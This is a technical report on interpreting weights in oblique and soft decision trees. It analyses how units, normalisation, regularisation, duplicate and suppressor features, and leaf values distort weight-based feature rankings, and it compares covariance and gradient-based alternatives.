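1. The weights in the ranking are comparable with one another.
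2. A feature with a large weight moves the node's decision.
3. The node's decision moves the tree's output.
4. The ranking does not depend on the training run.
5. A feature that the model uses is a reason that a person would recognise.

If all five hold, the features with the largest weights are the model's reasons. Each premise needs its own kind of evidence.

Whether the weights are comparable depends on the units and spread of the features. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) assumes that the features are normalised when it treats a larger weight as a larger contribution. Yang lists the dependence on scaling as a limitation of reading node weights.

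To find out whether a large weight affects a node's decision, one must check how often a realistic change in the feature would send the inputs that reach the node down the other branch. Moayyedi and Yang describe an extreme case in which all the weights at a node have shrunk almost to zero, so the sign of the bias alone determines the branch. Even the largest weight at such a node has practically no effect on which branch an input takes.

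How much a node's decision affects the output depends on the leaves below the node and on the path probabilities. If both branches lead to the same prediction, the decision makes no difference, however large the weights are. If the tree averages over its leaves, readers also have to consider several paths at once, as Marton notes.

Retraining the tree provides evidence about the training run. Fisher and colleagues warn that models with almost equal accuracy may rely on entirely different features. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated (collinear). A bank needs the premise about the training run if it wants to draw conclusions about borrowers in general or expects next year's tree to decide for the same reasons, but not if it only wants to describe the one tree it uses.

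### Would a person recognise the reason?

Experiments on the tree cannot establish the last premise by themselves, because it also concerns what the features mean to people. Lipton notes that explaining a model part by part requires interpretable inputs, so some models with anonymous or highly engineered features cannot be explained this way.

A weighted sum of familiar features may itself be unfamiliar. *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (2023) asks whether a doctor would accept a cancer diagnosis from a linear model based on a weighted sum of tumour size and other measurements. The sum is easy to calculate, but it is not a medical quantity. Similarly, the credit node adds 0.8 times an applicant's balance to 0.6 times their age. A loan officer understands balance and age, but has no name for their weighted sum and no independent reason to think that it should exceed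 0.5.

A weighted sum also combines evidence differently from most reasons people give. Frosst and Hinton hold that each decision in their tree is at a level of abstraction a reader can engage with directly. At their node for telling 3s from 8s, a person would say the digit is an 8 because both gaps in the 3 are closed. The node only adds up ink, so a thick stroke across one gap can make up for missing ink in the other. The two rules agree on typical digits but can disagree on unusual ones.

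Training does not reward the tree for using human reasons. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, observe that people share concepts partly because they need to communicate, whereas a model can be trained without that need and can often succeed with shortcuts. Their argument is about deep networks, but it also applies to trees. In Frosst and Hinton's trees, a feature may have a large weight near the root because it helps to divide the examples evenly, which is not a reason for a diagnosis.

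Freiesleben and König also distinguish an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons for it. The pneumonia model shows how a ranking can blur the two. A doctor who saw asthma near the top of a ranking by absolute weight would probably approve, since asthma is sensible to consider in a patient with pneumonia. But the model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. The absolute values would hide this, so the doctor would be wrong about how asthma affected the prediction.

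Restoring a weight's sign helps, but not always. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the association with vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. The weight on vaccination describes its role alongside the model's other features, but someone who says "because she was vaccinated" rarely means a role that depends on those features.

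One way to test this premise is to show people the ranking and ask them to predict how the tree will classify new inputs. Someone who has understood the tree's reasons should do better at this than someone who has seen only its past decisions. This test would be more informative than asking experts whether the ranking looks sensible, which is similar to Moattari's comparison of word rankings with human labels. A sensible-looking ranking can be wrong, and experts may reject a correct one because, as Haufe and colleagues note, a model can use real patterns that people do not yet know about. Ewald and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners chose between explanation methods largely on superficial grounds, including whether the results agreed with their intuition.

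Another approach is to choose features that make the premise more likely to hold. *ConceptTree* (2026) builds decision trees for robot manipulation from named, task-specific concepts instead of raw inputs, and reports that a few dominant concepts account for most of a typical decision path. A person can read each test in familiar words, but those words are only as reliable as the step that turns raw inputs into concepts. If that step labels a full cup as empty, the reason read from the tree will be easy to understand but false.

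## Units, spread and correlated features

Using a node's weights to explain its decisions assumes that the weights are comparable with one another. A weight can be large because its feature contributes a lot to separating the inputs, but also because the feature is measured in large units, because another feature carries some of the same information, or because the feature helps cancel noise.

### The same test in different units

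The credit node from the start of this report adds 0.8 times an applicant's balance to 0.6 times their age and subtracts 0.5, with both features measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose the average balance is 8,000 euros with a standard deviation of 4,000, and the average age is 40 with a standard deviation of 12. In euros and years, the same test is

0.0002 × balance + 0.05 × age − 4.1 > 0

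An applicant aged 46 with 12,000 euros still gets 2.4 + 2.3 − 4.1 = 0.6, but the weight on age is now 250 times the weight on balance.

Multiplying a feature by any positive number c and dividing its weight by c leaves every prediction unchanged, because w·x = (w/c)·(c·x). A suitable choice of units can therefore put any feature with a non-zero weight at the top of the ranking.

| How the features are measured | Weight on balance | Weight on age | Larger weight |
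|---|---|---|---|
| Euros and years | 0.0002 | 0.05 | Age |
| Thousands of euros and years | 0.2 | 0.05 | Balance |
| Thousands of euros and decades | 0.2 | 0.5 | Age |
| Standard deviations | 0.8 | 0.6 | Balance |

Weight shares don't solve this. The share of balance is 0.4% in the first row and 80% in the second.

In the table, the tree is already trained and changing the units changes only the notation, but units also affect training. The slope of a gate with respect to a weight is proportional to the feature's value, so gradient descent takes bigger steps on the weights of features with large values. Training the same kind of tree on the same data, once in euros and once in thousands of euros, may therefore produce trees that make different predictions.

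### Standard deviations or a fixed range

The usual remedy is to put all features on a common scale before training. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, describe the common methods as variations on one formula, which subtracts one number from each feature and divides the result by another. Standardising subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Min–max scaling subtracts the minimum and divides by the range, so that every feature runs from 0 to 1.

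For a given test, the weight of a standardised feature is how much the node's sum changes when the feature increases by one standard deviation. After min–max scaling, the weight is how much the sum changes when the feature goes from its lowest value in the data to its highest. If balances run from 0 to 24,000 euros and ages from 18 to 78, the min–max weights at the credit node are 4.8 for balance and 3 for age.

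Larsson and Wallin warn that min–max scaling is sensitive to outliers. Suppose the data contain 1,000 applicants and the bank adds one more, with a balance of 200,000 euros. If the test stays the same, the min–max weight on balance rises from 4.8 to 40, over 13 times the weight on age. The new applicant also affects standardising, raising the standard deviation from 4,000 to about 7,300 euros and the standardised weight from 0.8 to about 1.45.

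Extreme values also depend on sample size. A bell-shaped feature typically spans about 5 standard deviations in a sample of 100 and about 6.5 in a sample of 1,000, so its min–max weight grows with the dataset, while the range of a yes/no feature stays at 1. Collecting more data can therefore be enough on its own to move continuous features up a ranking that uses min–max scaling.

### Binary and skewed features

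A feature that is 1 for a fraction q of the inputs and 0 for the rest has variance q − q² and standard deviation √(q − q²). The standard deviation is 0.5 when half the inputs have the feature, but about 0.1 when 1% do.

If a previous stroke adds 2 to a node's sum, each standard deviation of blood pressure adds 0.6, and 1% of patients have had a stroke, the standardised weights are 0.2 for stroke and 0.6 for blood pressure. Blood pressure ranks first, although a stroke changes a patient's sum more than any ordinary difference in blood pressure does. The standardised weights are still correct, because they measure how much each feature contributes to the variation between patients, and few patients have had a stroke.

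Larsson and Wallin prefer a comparison from the statistician Andrew Gelman, which treats a switch from 0 to 1 in a binary feature as equivalent to a change of two standard deviations in a continuous one. On this basis stroke leads by 2 to 1.2. For a binary feature that half the inputs have, a switch is two standard deviations, so the comparison gives the same result as standardising. The rarer the feature, the more the two methods differ. Larsson and Wallin add that knowledge of the data should settle the matter where possible. This is sensible, because a doctor can't use a formula to decide whether a stroke is more like two standard deviations of blood pressure or four.

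Scaling has a further effect if training penalises large weights. An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the error that training minimises, and an L1 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of their absolute values. Both discourage large weights, so a feature that needs a large weight because of its scale is at a disadvantage. Larsson and Wallin worked out the consequences for linear regression. Take 500 examples, a penalty strength of 50, no noise, and uncorrelated binary features that each have a true effect of 1. Their formulas then give these estimates:

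| Penalty, with features coded 0 and 1 | Half the examples have the feature | 1% have the feature |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| L1 | 0.60 | 0 |

The rare feature has the same effect as the common one, but a reader of the weights would conclude that the rare one hardly matters. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation makes the L2 penalty shrink both effects equally. The L1 penalty requires dividing by the variance instead. Both scalings make the estimates for rare features less precise. The theory assumes uncorrelated features, but a simulation with correlated ones showed the same pattern. In the simulation, 20 of 1,000 binary features had equal effects on the outcome. Without scaling, the L1 estimate for the most imbalanced of the 20, which had the same value in 99% of the examples, was consistently zero.

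Rankings on real data can be just as sensitive to scaling. On a chemical dataset called triazines, Larsson and Wallin fitted a linear model with an L1 penalty and standardised features, then refitted it after dividing each feature by its largest absolute value. The five features with the largest weights in the first model all had a weight of zero in the second. The exact figures don't carry over to a soft tree, because each node's sum passes through a gate and other nodes also contribute to the prediction. But the same cause applies, since the penalty acts on the weights in the same way.

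Skewed features make standardised weights hard to compare, even without a penalty. Suppose 90% of patients have never been in hospital and the other 10% have been admitted ten times. The number of admissions then has a standard deviation of 3, so if each admission adds 0.2 to a node's sum, the standardised weight is 0.6, the same as for blood pressure. But blood pressure moves nearly every patient's sum a little, whereas admissions add 2 for one patient in ten and nothing for everyone else. Taking logarithms is a common way to reduce skew, but unlike a change of units, it changes which tests a node can express, so a ranking for logged features describes a different tree.

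### How much a feature varies at the node

Analysts usually standardise features once, over all the data. Every feature then has a standard deviation of 1 at the root, which all the inputs reach. A lower node receives only the inputs that earlier tests sent to it, and the features used in those tests vary less among those inputs.

Suppose the root sends everyone above the average age to the right, and the next node again sends right those who are more than one standard deviation above the average. If age is normally distributed, its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.60 after the first test and to 0.45 after the second. At the node this last group reaches, a weight of 2 on age shifts the sum by about 0.9 for a typical difference between inputs, while a weight of 1 on a feature that still has its full spread shifts it by 1. Ranking by weight puts age first, even though the other feature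 does more to separate the inputs that reach the node.

A feature can also vary more at a deep node than in the data as a whole. If 1% of all patients have had a stroke, but earlier tests send patients with related symptoms to a node where half have had one, the stroke feature's standard deviation there is about five times its overall value. Its weight at that node then understates its role by the same factor.

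Aldinucci and Lapucci (2023), in *Loss-Optimal Classification Trees*, correct for this by multiplying each weight by the feature's standard deviation among the training examples that reach the node:

rⱼₜ = wⱼₜ · σⱼₜ, where σⱼₜ = √[ (1/Nₜ) Σ (xᵢⱼ − μⱼₜ)² ]

Here wⱼₜ is the weight on feature j at node t. The sum runs over the Nₜ training examples i that reach the node, and μⱼₜ is the average of feature j among them. The result doesn't depend on the units, since multiplying a feature by c multiplies its standard deviation by c and divides its weight by c. The result is also the same whether the analyst standardised the features or scaled them to a fixed range, provided the trained test is the same.

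Aldinucci and Lapucci use trees with hard oblique tests, where each node is a small logistic regression with an L1 penalty that sets many weights to zero. Their example is a tree for a heart-disease dataset with 296 patients and 13 features. It has three internal nodes on two levels, each labelled with the features it uses and their values of r. They standardised the features before training, so r is practically the same as the weight at the root, and the correction can only reorder the features at the two lower nodes. They keep the sign of r and read positive values as pushing a patient towards the positive class. This works because they train every node to separate the two classes, with the positive one on the right. In an ordinary soft tree, the sign only shows which branch a higher value of the feature makes more likely.

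In a soft tree, every input reaches every node to some degree, so it is natural to weight each example by its path probability when computing the mean and standard deviation. In either kind of tree, the correction needs enough examples at the node. With 30 examples, the standard deviation of a bell-shaped feature has a standard error of about 13%, and a rare binary feature may not vary at all. A feature that is constant among the training examples at a node gets a score of 0, even if it varies in new inputs.

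Aldinucci and Lapucci evaluated their trees for accuracy, sparsity and training time, and did not test whether r puts the features in the right order. It does have a clear meaning in one case. If the features are uncorrelated at the node, the variance of the node's sum is exactly the sum of the squared values of r, so each r² is the part of the variance that comes from that feature. If they are correlated, the variance also contains a term for each pair,

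2 · rⱼ · rₖ · (correlation between j and k)

and this term belongs to both features jointly. Multiplying by the spread corrects for units and for the sorting done by earlier tests, but it cannot divide what two features contribute together.

### Duplicate features

The extreme case is a dataset that contains the same feature twice, such as a temperature that two departments of a hospital both entered. If x₁ and x₂ are identical, then

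w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)x₁

and only the sum of the two weights affects the node. Suppose this sum is 3, and an unrelated third feature with the same spread has a weight of 2. The node relies more on the temperature than on the third feature, but whether the ranking agrees depends on how training happened to split the 3.

| Weights on the two copies | Feature ranked first | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
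|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | One of the copies | 3 | 9 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | Third feature | 3 | 4.5 |
| 10 and −7 | Both copies ahead of the third | 17 | 149 |

The last two columns give the two copies' contribution to each penalty, before multiplying by the penalty's strength. An L2 penalty is smallest when the weight is split equally, so it reliably pushes both copies below the third feature. Ten copies would get 0.3 each, so the more often a dataset records the same thing, the less important each copy appears. Splitting the weight of 3 equally between two copies also halves its L2 penalty, so training tends to shrink the total weight less.

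When a weight is divided between two copies of a feature, the L1 penalty is the same for every division in which the parts don't have opposite signs. Weights of 3 and 0, 1.5 and 1.5, or 2.9 and 0.1 all give the same penalty, so which pair is learned depends on the training algorithm. A weight of zero at one of Aldinucci and Lapucci's sparse nodes therefore doesn't mean that the feature is uninformative, since the node may already use a near-copy of it.

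The choice of unit also determines which of two identical measurements looks more important. Suppose the second copy uses a unit half as large, so its values are twice as big. Getting the same joint effect then takes a weight of 3 on the first copy alone or 1.5 on the second alone, so the L1 penalty puts all the weight on the second. The L2 penalty gives 0.6 to the first copy and 1.2 to the second, so the second supplies four fifths of the joint effect.

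Without a penalty, the split depends on the random starting weights. The two copies have the same values, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step and the difference between them stays constant. If the weights start at 0.4 and −0.2 and their sum has to reach 3, they end at 1.8 and 1.2, and the first copy's weight is larger only because it started higher.

Exact copies of a feature are easy to find and delete, but near-copies, such as neighbouring pixels or body weight and body mass index, are more common. The same reasoning applies to them approximately, since moving weight from one near-copy to another barely changes the predictions. An analyst who knows which features belong together can add their weights before taking the absolute value, which gives the group a score that doesn't depend on how the weight is divided among them. The features need to be on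 the same scale, and the method gets less exact as their correlation falls.

### Features that cancel noise

Correlation can also give a large weight to a feature that has no association with the class. The example comes from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), who used it in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* to warn brain researchers against reading classifier weights as a map of where a process happens in the brain. They point out that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place.

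Suppose one sensor records a brain signal s mixed with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The class depends only on s, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The first sensor alone is unreliable, because a reading of 2 could come from the positive class with a disturbance of 1 or from the negative class with a disturbance of 3. The second sensor measures the disturbance, so x₁ − x₂ = s. A node with weights (1, −1) therefore recovers s exactly and classifies every input correctly. The two sensors tie for first when ranked by absolute weight, although x₂ on its own would be no better than guessing. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor, because it improves the prediction by suppressing noise in another feature.

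In the earlier example of a model that uses age to correct blood pressure, age has the same role as the second sensor. Wilming and colleagues warn that a clinician who sees a large weight on such a feature may conclude that it affects disease risk, while one who knows that it doesn't may reject a good classifier.

Oblique trees are well suited to this kind of correction, because a single node can subtract x₂ from x₁.

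The suppressor's weight describes the formula correctly. Editing only x₂ in the patient's record changes the node's sum. But if the disturbance itself gets stronger, both sensor readings rise together and the sum stays the same. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe et al.) uses a similar example to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature, since the output there is independent of the suppressor despite its large weight.

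How large can the weight on a suppressor be? In their second example, Haufe and colleagues choose the data so that the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio 1 to 2, with the larger weight on the feature that has the same average in both classes. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for the first feature and practically nil for the second, and combining them raises it to 0.92. Wilming and colleagues later derived a general formula for problems of this type. The ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative feature's weight is

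w₂/w₁ = −c · s₁/s₂

where c is the correlation between the features within each class, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations within each class. A weakly correlated suppressor gets a small weight, unless it also has a small spread. With equal spreads and a correlation of 0.2, its weight is only a fifth of the other's.

The factor s₁/s₂ shows that the 1-to-2 ratio is again partly a matter of units. In that example, the informative feature has a standard deviation of 1.81 and the suppressor has one of 0.39. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation reverses the order, with scores of 1.81 for the informative feature and 0.77 for the suppressor. After this correction, the suppressor can never outrank the informative feature in this two-feature setting, though it comes close if the noise is strong. For example, with a disturbance of standard deviation 3, the scores for the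 two sensors are 3.16 and −3.

Duplicate features remove this protection. If the node receives two copies of the first sensor and one of the second, weights of 0.5, 0.5 and −1 still recover s exactly. After correction for spread, the scores are 1.58, 1.58 and −3, so the second sensor ranks first, although it is the only feature with no information about the class.

### Replacing weights with covariances

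Haufe and colleagues propose a simple replacement for the weights of a linear model. For each feature, they compute the covariance between the feature and the model's output:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, w·x)

The covariance is positive if the feature and the output tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero if they have no linear relationship. In the sensor example, the output is s. The first sensor contains s, so its covariance with the output is the variance of s, which is 1. The second sensor contains only d, which is unrelated to s, so its covariance with the output is 0.

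| Node | Weights | Weight × spread | Covariance with the node's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sensors, s + d and d | 1, −1 | 3.16, −3 | 1, 0 |
| Second example of Haufe and colleagues | 1, 2 | 1.81, 0.77 | 2.67, 0 |
| Two copies of s + d, and d | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 1.58, 1.58, −3 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Two copies of a feature, and an unrelated one | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 3, 3, 2 |

The last row shows that covariances also handle duplicates. Both copies get a score of 3 however training splits the weight between them, and both rank above the third feature. If all the features are uncorrelated, the covariance is the weight multiplied by the feature's variance. For standardised features it then equals the weight, which is when one can safely read weights directly. Haufe and colleagues say this condition hardly ever holds for brain recordings.

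Covariances, like weights, depend on units, so a ranking needs standardised features or has to divide each covariance by the feature's standard deviation. A covariance measures how closely a feature varies with the node's sum, whether or not the formula contains that feature. If training puts all the weight on one of the two copies, both still score 3, though changing the unweighted copy would have no effect on the node. Weights are therefore the better guide to which inputs one can delete without affecting the tree.

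In a 2021 benchmark, Wilming and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. At each of five signal strengths, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The signal distinguishing the two classes was in the upper left and lower left corners. A disturbance unrelated to the class was in the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated noise covered the whole image. They required important features to be associated with the class, so any importance assigned to the right half was false. They trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset, and at the strongest signal the classifiers were almost always right on the other 200.

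They then scored each explanation method by AUC, which here measures how well the method separates pixels with class information from pixels without any. At the strongest signal, the covariance method scored close to a perfect 1. The classifier's own weights also highlighted the upper right corner, which contained only the disturbance. Methods that shuffle one feature at a time levelled off at about 0.6, as did LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a linear model around it. In a harder version, with the signal only in the upper left corner and fully covered by the disturbance, the methods misled by suppressors got worse at keeping uninformative pixels out of their top ranks.

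The weights in the upper right corner correctly describe what the classifier computes, so they count as errors only under that requirement. The benchmark also makes the problem severe, because the disturbance was almost six times as strong as even the strongest signal. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields. They recommend simulations with realistic data from each field. This would also suit a tree for clinical records.

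### Can the remedy work inside a tree?

A single covariance per feature suits a model with one weighted sum. A tree has a different sum at every node. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the idea to models that behave differently in different regions. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model around one input, as LIME does. It then replaces the weights of this local model with covariances, giving more weight to training examples near the input:

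aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

Here ỹ is the output of the local model, and λ is a small constant that keeps the result stable when few examples are nearby.

Their simplest example has three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and a class that depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier multiplies x₁ − x₃ by x₂ + x₃. Around almost any input, a linear approximation gives x₃ some weight, but by their calculation PatternLocal gives it none. That calculation assumes that the features have the same covariances inside the neighbourhood as in the whole dataset, which is only reasonable if the neighbourhood is wide. In a narrow, round neighbourhood, the features are almost uncorrelated, so the scores are again proportional to the local weights.

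Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on two kinds of neural network. On artificial images in which shapes made of four blocks distinguish the classes, it clearly outperformed the alternatives when the class depended on a combination of two shapes. When the shapes could move and rotate against correlated noise, it still beat the other explanation methods, but simple edge-detection filters, which ignore the classifier, did as well or better. On brain scans with artificial lesions, where the edges were less clear, its explanations matched the lesions better than LIME's did. The researchers tuned every method using the known positions of the shapes and lesions, which someone with real data would not have.

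At first sight, a tree node seems an easier case than a neural network because it already has an exact weighted sum and needs no local approximation. Its neighbourhood is the set of training examples that reach it or, in a soft tree, all the examples weighted by path probability. Replacing ỹ with the node's own sum gives a covariance score for every node. At the root, which every input reaches, this is the method of Haufe and colleagues except for the constant in the denominator.

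Below the root, the earlier tests change how the features relate to the class. In the two-sensor example, suppose the classes are equally common, the disturbance is bell-shaped with standard deviation 1, and the root tests only whether x₁ is above 0. An input from the negative class goes right only if its disturbance is greater than 1, so among the inputs that go right, x₂ averages 1.53 in the negative class and 0.29 in the positive class. x₂ is therefore strongly associated with the class at this node, although it has no association with the class in the full dataset.

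If the node on the right uses the weights (1, −1), its covariance scores are 0.38 for x₁ and −0.62 for x₂. The suppressor, x₂, therefore ranks first, although the covariance method was meant to remove it. The scores are accurate for the inputs at this node, where a high reading on the second sensor indicates the negative class, but they would mislead a reader who applied them to patients in general. Computing the covariances over the whole dataset returns the score of x₂ to 0, but half of the inputs in that calculation never reach the node.

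## From one node's weights to the tree's output

A node weight describes how a feature affects one gate. The resulting change in the prediction depends on the rest of the tree, including the leaves, which most weight-based rankings leave out. For a soft tree that averages its leaves, an exact formula gives the effect of a small change in a feature, and the node weight is only one factor in it.

### The slope of the output

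Let V be the expected output at a node, meaning the prediction that the part of the tree below it would make if the input started there. At a leaf, V is the leaf's fixed class probability. At an internal node with gate g,

V = (1 − g) · V_left + g · V_right

If feature j increases slightly, the gate moves and shifts some probability from one branch to the other. This changes V by the size of the shift times V_right − V_left. The values of V_left and V_right may change too, because the feature also acts on gates further down. Repeating the argument at those lower nodes until only leaves remain gives a sum with one term per internal node:

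change in output per unit of feature j = Σ β · wₙⱼ · gₙ(1 − gₙ) · Pₙ · (V_right − V_left)

The factor β · wₙⱼ · gₙ(1 − gₙ) is the slope of the gate at node n. It is multiplied by Pₙ, the node's path probability, because a shift at a node affects the tree's output only to the extent that the input reaches that node. In *The Tree Ensemble Layer*, Hazimeh, Ponomareva and colleagues (2020) derive a version of the formula for gates of other shapes, which they need to train neural-network layers placed in front of the trees.

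The formula removes two of the ambiguities in weight-based rankings. The slope is the same whether a paper expresses steepness through β or through larger weights, because only their product counts. It is also the same whichever branch is on the right, because swapping a node's branches and reversing the signs of its weights and bias also reverses the sign of V_right − V_left. Units still matter, since the slope is per unit of the feature.

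Suppose that in the example tree, from left to right, the left child's leaves give class 1 probabilities of 0.10 and 0.12, and the right child's leaves give 0.20 and 0.90. For an input that is average in every feature, all three gates equal 0.5.

| Node | g(1 − g) | Path probability | V_right − V_left | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0.25 | 1 | 0.55 − 0.11 = 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Left child | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0025 |
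| Right child | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.0875 |

Multiplying each product by the node's weights and adding up gives

- feature 1: 2 × 0.11 + 1 × 0.0875 = 0.31
- feature 2: 1 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.0875 = 0.37
- feature 3: 5 × 0.0025 = 0.01

Feature 2 ranks first here, but for the same tree, feature 3 ranks first by summed absolute weights and feature 1 ranks first by weight shares multiplied by the fraction of the data.

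### What the weights leave out

Feature 3 has the largest weight in the tree, but it acts only at the left child, whose two leaves have almost the same output. Even if the feature's value went from minus infinity to plus infinity, the tree's output would change by less than 0.02. Raising the weight from 5 to 500 would not raise that limit. No recipe that uses only weights and routing can detect this, because the difference between the branches depends on the leaves. Recipes that include the quality of the split come closer to measuring the feature's effect on the output.

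The leaf values also determine the direction of an effect. Suppose we swap the right child's leaf values, so that its left leaf gives 0.9 and its right leaf 0.2. The weights, path probabilities and rankings computed from them stay the same, but the slope of feature 2 for the average input changes from 0.37 to −0.15. The feature still raises the output through the root, but now lowers it by more through the right child. With other leaf values the two effects could cancel, and a feature with large weights at two nodes would then have a slope of zero for that input.

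Some rankings do include the path probability Pₙ by multiplying a node's weights by the fraction of the data that reaches the node. This fraction is the average of Pₙ over the dataset, and Pₙ for a single input can be far from that average.

None of the weight-based recipes, by contrast, accounts for saturation. A gate is saturated when it is so close to 0 or 1 that a small change in its sum hardly moves it. The factor g(1 − g) is 0.25 at a gate of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99. Large weights cause saturation because they push the sums of most inputs far from zero. Suppose a node uses one standard normal feature, with no bias and β = 1. The slope of its gate, averaged over the inputs, is about 0.21 if the weight is 1, 0.38 if it is 5 and 0.39 if it is 10, and it can't exceed 0.40. Doubling a weight of 5 therefore barely raises the average slope, although it doubles the feature's score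 in a ranking by absolute weight.

Explanation II of Ding and colleagues gives a node more credit the more confidently its gate decides, whereas the slope gives it less. Both are reasonable, but they measure different things. A confident gate may be the main reason an input reached its leaf, and for the same reason a small change in the input won't move it to another leaf. Ding and colleagues also compute the slope, as explanation III, and write that it looked similar to explanation II because most gates on the path were close to hard. Nearly hard gates explain why explanations I and II would look alike, but not why explanation II would resemble the slope, which shrinks towards zero as gates harden.

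### Different inputs, different rankings

The weights are the same for every input, but all the other factors except β can change.

| Input (features 1, 2, 3) | Output | Slope for feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| (1, −0.5, 2) | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| (−1, 2, 0) | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| (−2, −1, 0) | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.023 |

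Each of the three features ranks first in at least one row. In the third row, the right child's gate is at 0.993, so feature 2 loses most of its influence and feature 1 ranks first through its effect at the root. In the last row, the input goes almost entirely to the left child, and feature 3 ranks first only because the other two features have almost no effect.

Blanquero, Carrizosa and colleagues (2022), in *On sparse optimal regression trees*, use slopes in this way to explain individual predictions. They trained a soft tree to predict house prices in 506 areas of Boston from 13 features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and plotted the 13 slopes for every area. More rooms raised the predicted price and more crime lowered it, by amounts that differed from area to area. Their leaves hold linear formulas instead of fixed values, so a feature can also change the prediction without changing any gate's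 output. This adds a term to the slope: the feature's coefficient at each leaf multiplied by the leaf's path probability, summed over the leaves. Ranking features by gate weights leaves out this term. It may well be the larger part of the slope, since the paper's accuracy experiments used very steep gates, which contribute almost nothing to the slope away from their boundaries.

The slopes also depend on whether the output is a raw score or a probability. In a tree like Yang's, which averages raw scores, V is a raw score. With two classes, the slope of the probability is the slope of V times p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is the same for all features, so it can't change their order for a single input, but it gives confident predictions less weight in an average over many inputs. With more than two classes, the slope of one class's probability also depends on the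 scores of the other classes.

Averaging the slopes over a dataset gives a ranking for the whole tree, but *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) warns that positive and negative effects can cancel, wrongly suggesting that a feature has no influence. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026), which uses forests of soft trees for decisions such as choosing a portfolio, avoids this by averaging absolute slopes over the training data. It then scales the results to add up to 1.

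However, the paper writes this average in two ways and wrongly treats them as equal. One takes the absolute value of the total slope, and the other takes the absolute value for each leaf and then adds them. When feature 3 rises from 0 in the example tree, probability moves from a leaf with 0.10 to a leaf with 0.12. The two changes nearly cancel in the total slope, leaving 0.0125. Adding their absolute values instead gives 0.0625 + 0.075 = 0.1375, which is 11 times as much and raises feature 3's share of the total importance for this input from 2% to 13%. The total slope is the better version to implement because the leaf-by-leaf sum ignores this cancellation, which reflects how little feature 3 matters when its two leaves nearly agree.

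### The limits of a slope

A slope describes an infinitesimal change, but people usually want to know about changes of a realistic size. Here is what happens to the average input when one feature moves by a full standard deviation and the others stay at 0:

| Feature | Slope | Change in output, one unit up | One unit down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | +0.31 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 0.37 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
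| 3 | 0.0125 | +0.005 | −0.005 |

Feature 2's slope is a fifth larger than feature 1's, but a full step down in either feature has nearly the same effect. The slope also overstates the effect of a full step in feature 3 by a factor of 2.5, because the gate saturates long before the step is complete.

*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* therefore recommends reporting the actual change in the prediction after a step of a stated size, commonly one standard deviation. The step must not lead outside the data. In the paper's example, a random forest learned a curve from values between −5 and 5, and one-unit steps starting above 4 gave erratic results because they ended outside that range. Steps also suit yes/no features, for which a slope means little because there are no values between yes and no. For example, one feature in the Boston data records whether an area borders the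 Charles River. An analyst can switch that value and record how the prediction changes.

Saturation causes a worse problem than inaccuracy because the slope can be almost zero even when the feature fully determines the prediction. In a tree with one node, one feature with a weight of 5, no bias, and leaf values of 0 and 1, a feature value of 3 gives a prediction of almost exactly 1, but the slope there is about 0.0000015. Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the slopes along a straight line from a reference input to the input in question. From 0 to 3, the line crosses the steep part of the gate, so the feature gets credit for 0.5, the full rise in the output. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* uses every training example in turn as the reference and averages the results. The credits then add up exactly to the difference between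 this prediction and the average prediction. The drawback is that the line may pass through combinations of feature values that never occur.

Researchers noticed early on that slopes can give odd results in neural networks too. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) examined an image classifier's prediction for a photograph of a camera and found that most of the pixels with steep slopes lay outside the camera. Even correctly calculated slopes can disagree with what a person would point to, because a classifier can be very sensitive to pixels that people ignore.

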